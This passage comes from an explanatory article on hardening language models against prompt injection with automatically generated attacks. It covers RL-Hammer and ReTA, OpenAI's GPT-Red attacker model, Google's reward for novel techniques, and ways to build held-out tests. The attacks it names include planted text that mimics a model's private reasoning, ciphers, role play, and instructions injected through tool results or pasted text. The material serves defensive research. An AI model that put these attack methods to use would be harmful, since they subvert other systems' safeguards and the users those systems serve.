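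The rise on InjecAgent is uncertain. The percentages match 108 and 129 successes in 420 cases. If the two sets of results were independent samples, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in nine. The experiment also compares the trained agent with the agent before any training, which can't show that the clustering caused the rise. That would require a second agent trained on an equal number of more varied attacks.

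In a follow-up experiment that came closer to this comparison, He and colleagues ran RL-Hammer with and without a reward for attacks that a dictionary of known strategies explained poorly. They divided each run into five phases, trained a new agent on the attacks from each phase, and tested it on ChatInject, another unseen attack family.

Without the extra reward, ChatInject's ASR rose from 20% in the first phase to 25% in the last. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. These trends are weak evidence that variety helps, because the final agents differ by only five points and the best agent from the run with the reward did no better than the first agent from the run without it. Something other than variety evidently has a large effect on these scores, since the two first-phase agents differed by 30 points even though the dictionary explained their training attacks almost equally well.

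The reasoning step in the last row of the table had a bigger effect than the variety reward. It cut the ASR of unseen fixed attacks from 19.6% to 4.2% and recovered some of the lost ability. ReTA, the full defence by He and colleagues, combines this reasoning with varied attacks and reinforcement learning, and it kept the ASR of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%. Because these components were combined, this result alone doesn't show how much the variety contributed.

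### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

By 2026, developers were training their own attacker models to produce such data. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-Red* how OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6, again mainly for prompt injection. The attacker model, GPT-Red, sends an attack to a defending model, reads what happened and revises the attack before submitting a final version, rather than working through a list of tactics. It earns a reward if the final version succeeds within the rules of the scenario, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. Both models learn from the result, so an attack stops earning rewards once the defender has learned to resist it.

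In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues addressed this by training it against many defenders at once, including models robust to different kinds of attack. No single trick works on all of them, so the attacker has to look for each defender's weakness. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which the researchers take as a sign that the attacker had learned a range of strategies.

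GPT-Red also found an attack that its makers hadn't seen before, in which planted text imitates the target's private reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. A taxonomy fixed before this discovery would have produced no training examples of the attack, unless a broader entry happened to generate some. Another research group independently found the same attack at about the same time, so a regularly updated taxonomy would soon have included it.

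OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 depend heavily on how far the test is from the training data:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% succeeded |
| New GPT-Red attacks in scenarios from a public competition | Under 4% succeeded |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and scenarios kept out of training | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% |

For the last row, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept whole datasets and every scenario involving coding agents out of training. This split is more demanding than Samvelyan and colleagues' division into archives, and its results are worse, though scoring errors keep some of these figures below 100% for any model. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks from the competition, but people had written those for earlier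 models.

Even the new attacks in the second row came from the attacker that supplied the training data, so they don't show how well the model would resist one that attacks differently. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injection. The results are therefore weak evidence about requests for forbidden content. OpenAI says that the model kept its abilities and didn't begin to refuse legitimate requests, but its announcement gives no figures for either claim.

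### What Google rewards, and a gap at Anthropic

According to Damianakis and Psounis, who cite Google's safety and security report on Gemini 4 Argon, the company's red-teaming system is rewarded for finding new ways to manipulate the target, but not for rewording a known one. Under such a rule, changing the bookshop's retired detective to a retired judge would presumably earn no reward.

Deciding what counts as a new technique is difficult. Damianakis and Psounis note that Google has published neither its division of techniques nor any coverage figures, so outsiders can't check how finely the system separates techniques. The system will count the detective and the judge as separate discoveries if the divisions are too fine, and will miss useful variants if they are too coarse.

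Besides varied tactics, training also needs attacks that arrive in different places. Damianakis and Psounis describe an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Training the model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user had pasted into the conversation. Adding more tactics would not have fixed this if all the attacks still came through tools.

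### Training on a borrowed taxonomy

Training a model on attacks from a borrowed taxonomy should protect it well against more attacks of the same kind. It will probably also give some protection against other attacks, since even the two-template data lowered the average ASR of unseen attacks. But the size of that benefit is hard to predict, and neither a held-out sample from the same program nor an average over several attack families will show which attacks still succeed.

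To look for gaps with little effort, a team could remove one of the ten attack styles in Rainbow Teaming's grid from the training data, train on the remaining 1,080 of the 1,200 prompts, and then run a new search that uses only the missing style. Repeating this for every style would show how well training on nine protects against the tenth. The team would first have to check the grid's style labels. If role play were the missing style, for example, a role-play prompt labeled as another style would stay in the training data and spoil the test.

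How a model learns to handle an attack may matter as much as the variety of attacks. In He and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning step trained the agent to check its actions against the user's task, which helped without any new tactics. Zeng and colleagues' fine-tuned summariser, which reduced every prompt to its core question, also blocked tactics missing from its training data. Both defences focus on what someone is asking for, which varies less between tactics than the wording does.

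Samvelyan and colleagues expect repeated rounds of search and training to make a model even more robust. But with a fixed list, each round makes the search a less useful measure of safety. Suppose that two more rounds cut the search's ASR from 39% to 5%, while an attack with ciphers, which aren't on the list, succeeds 60% of the time throughout. Despite the almost eightfold drop in the reported ASR, the model would be no safer against an attacker who knows about ciphers. A team that trains on one list therefore needs to test on attacks from another source and keep them out of the training data for as long as it uses them as a test.
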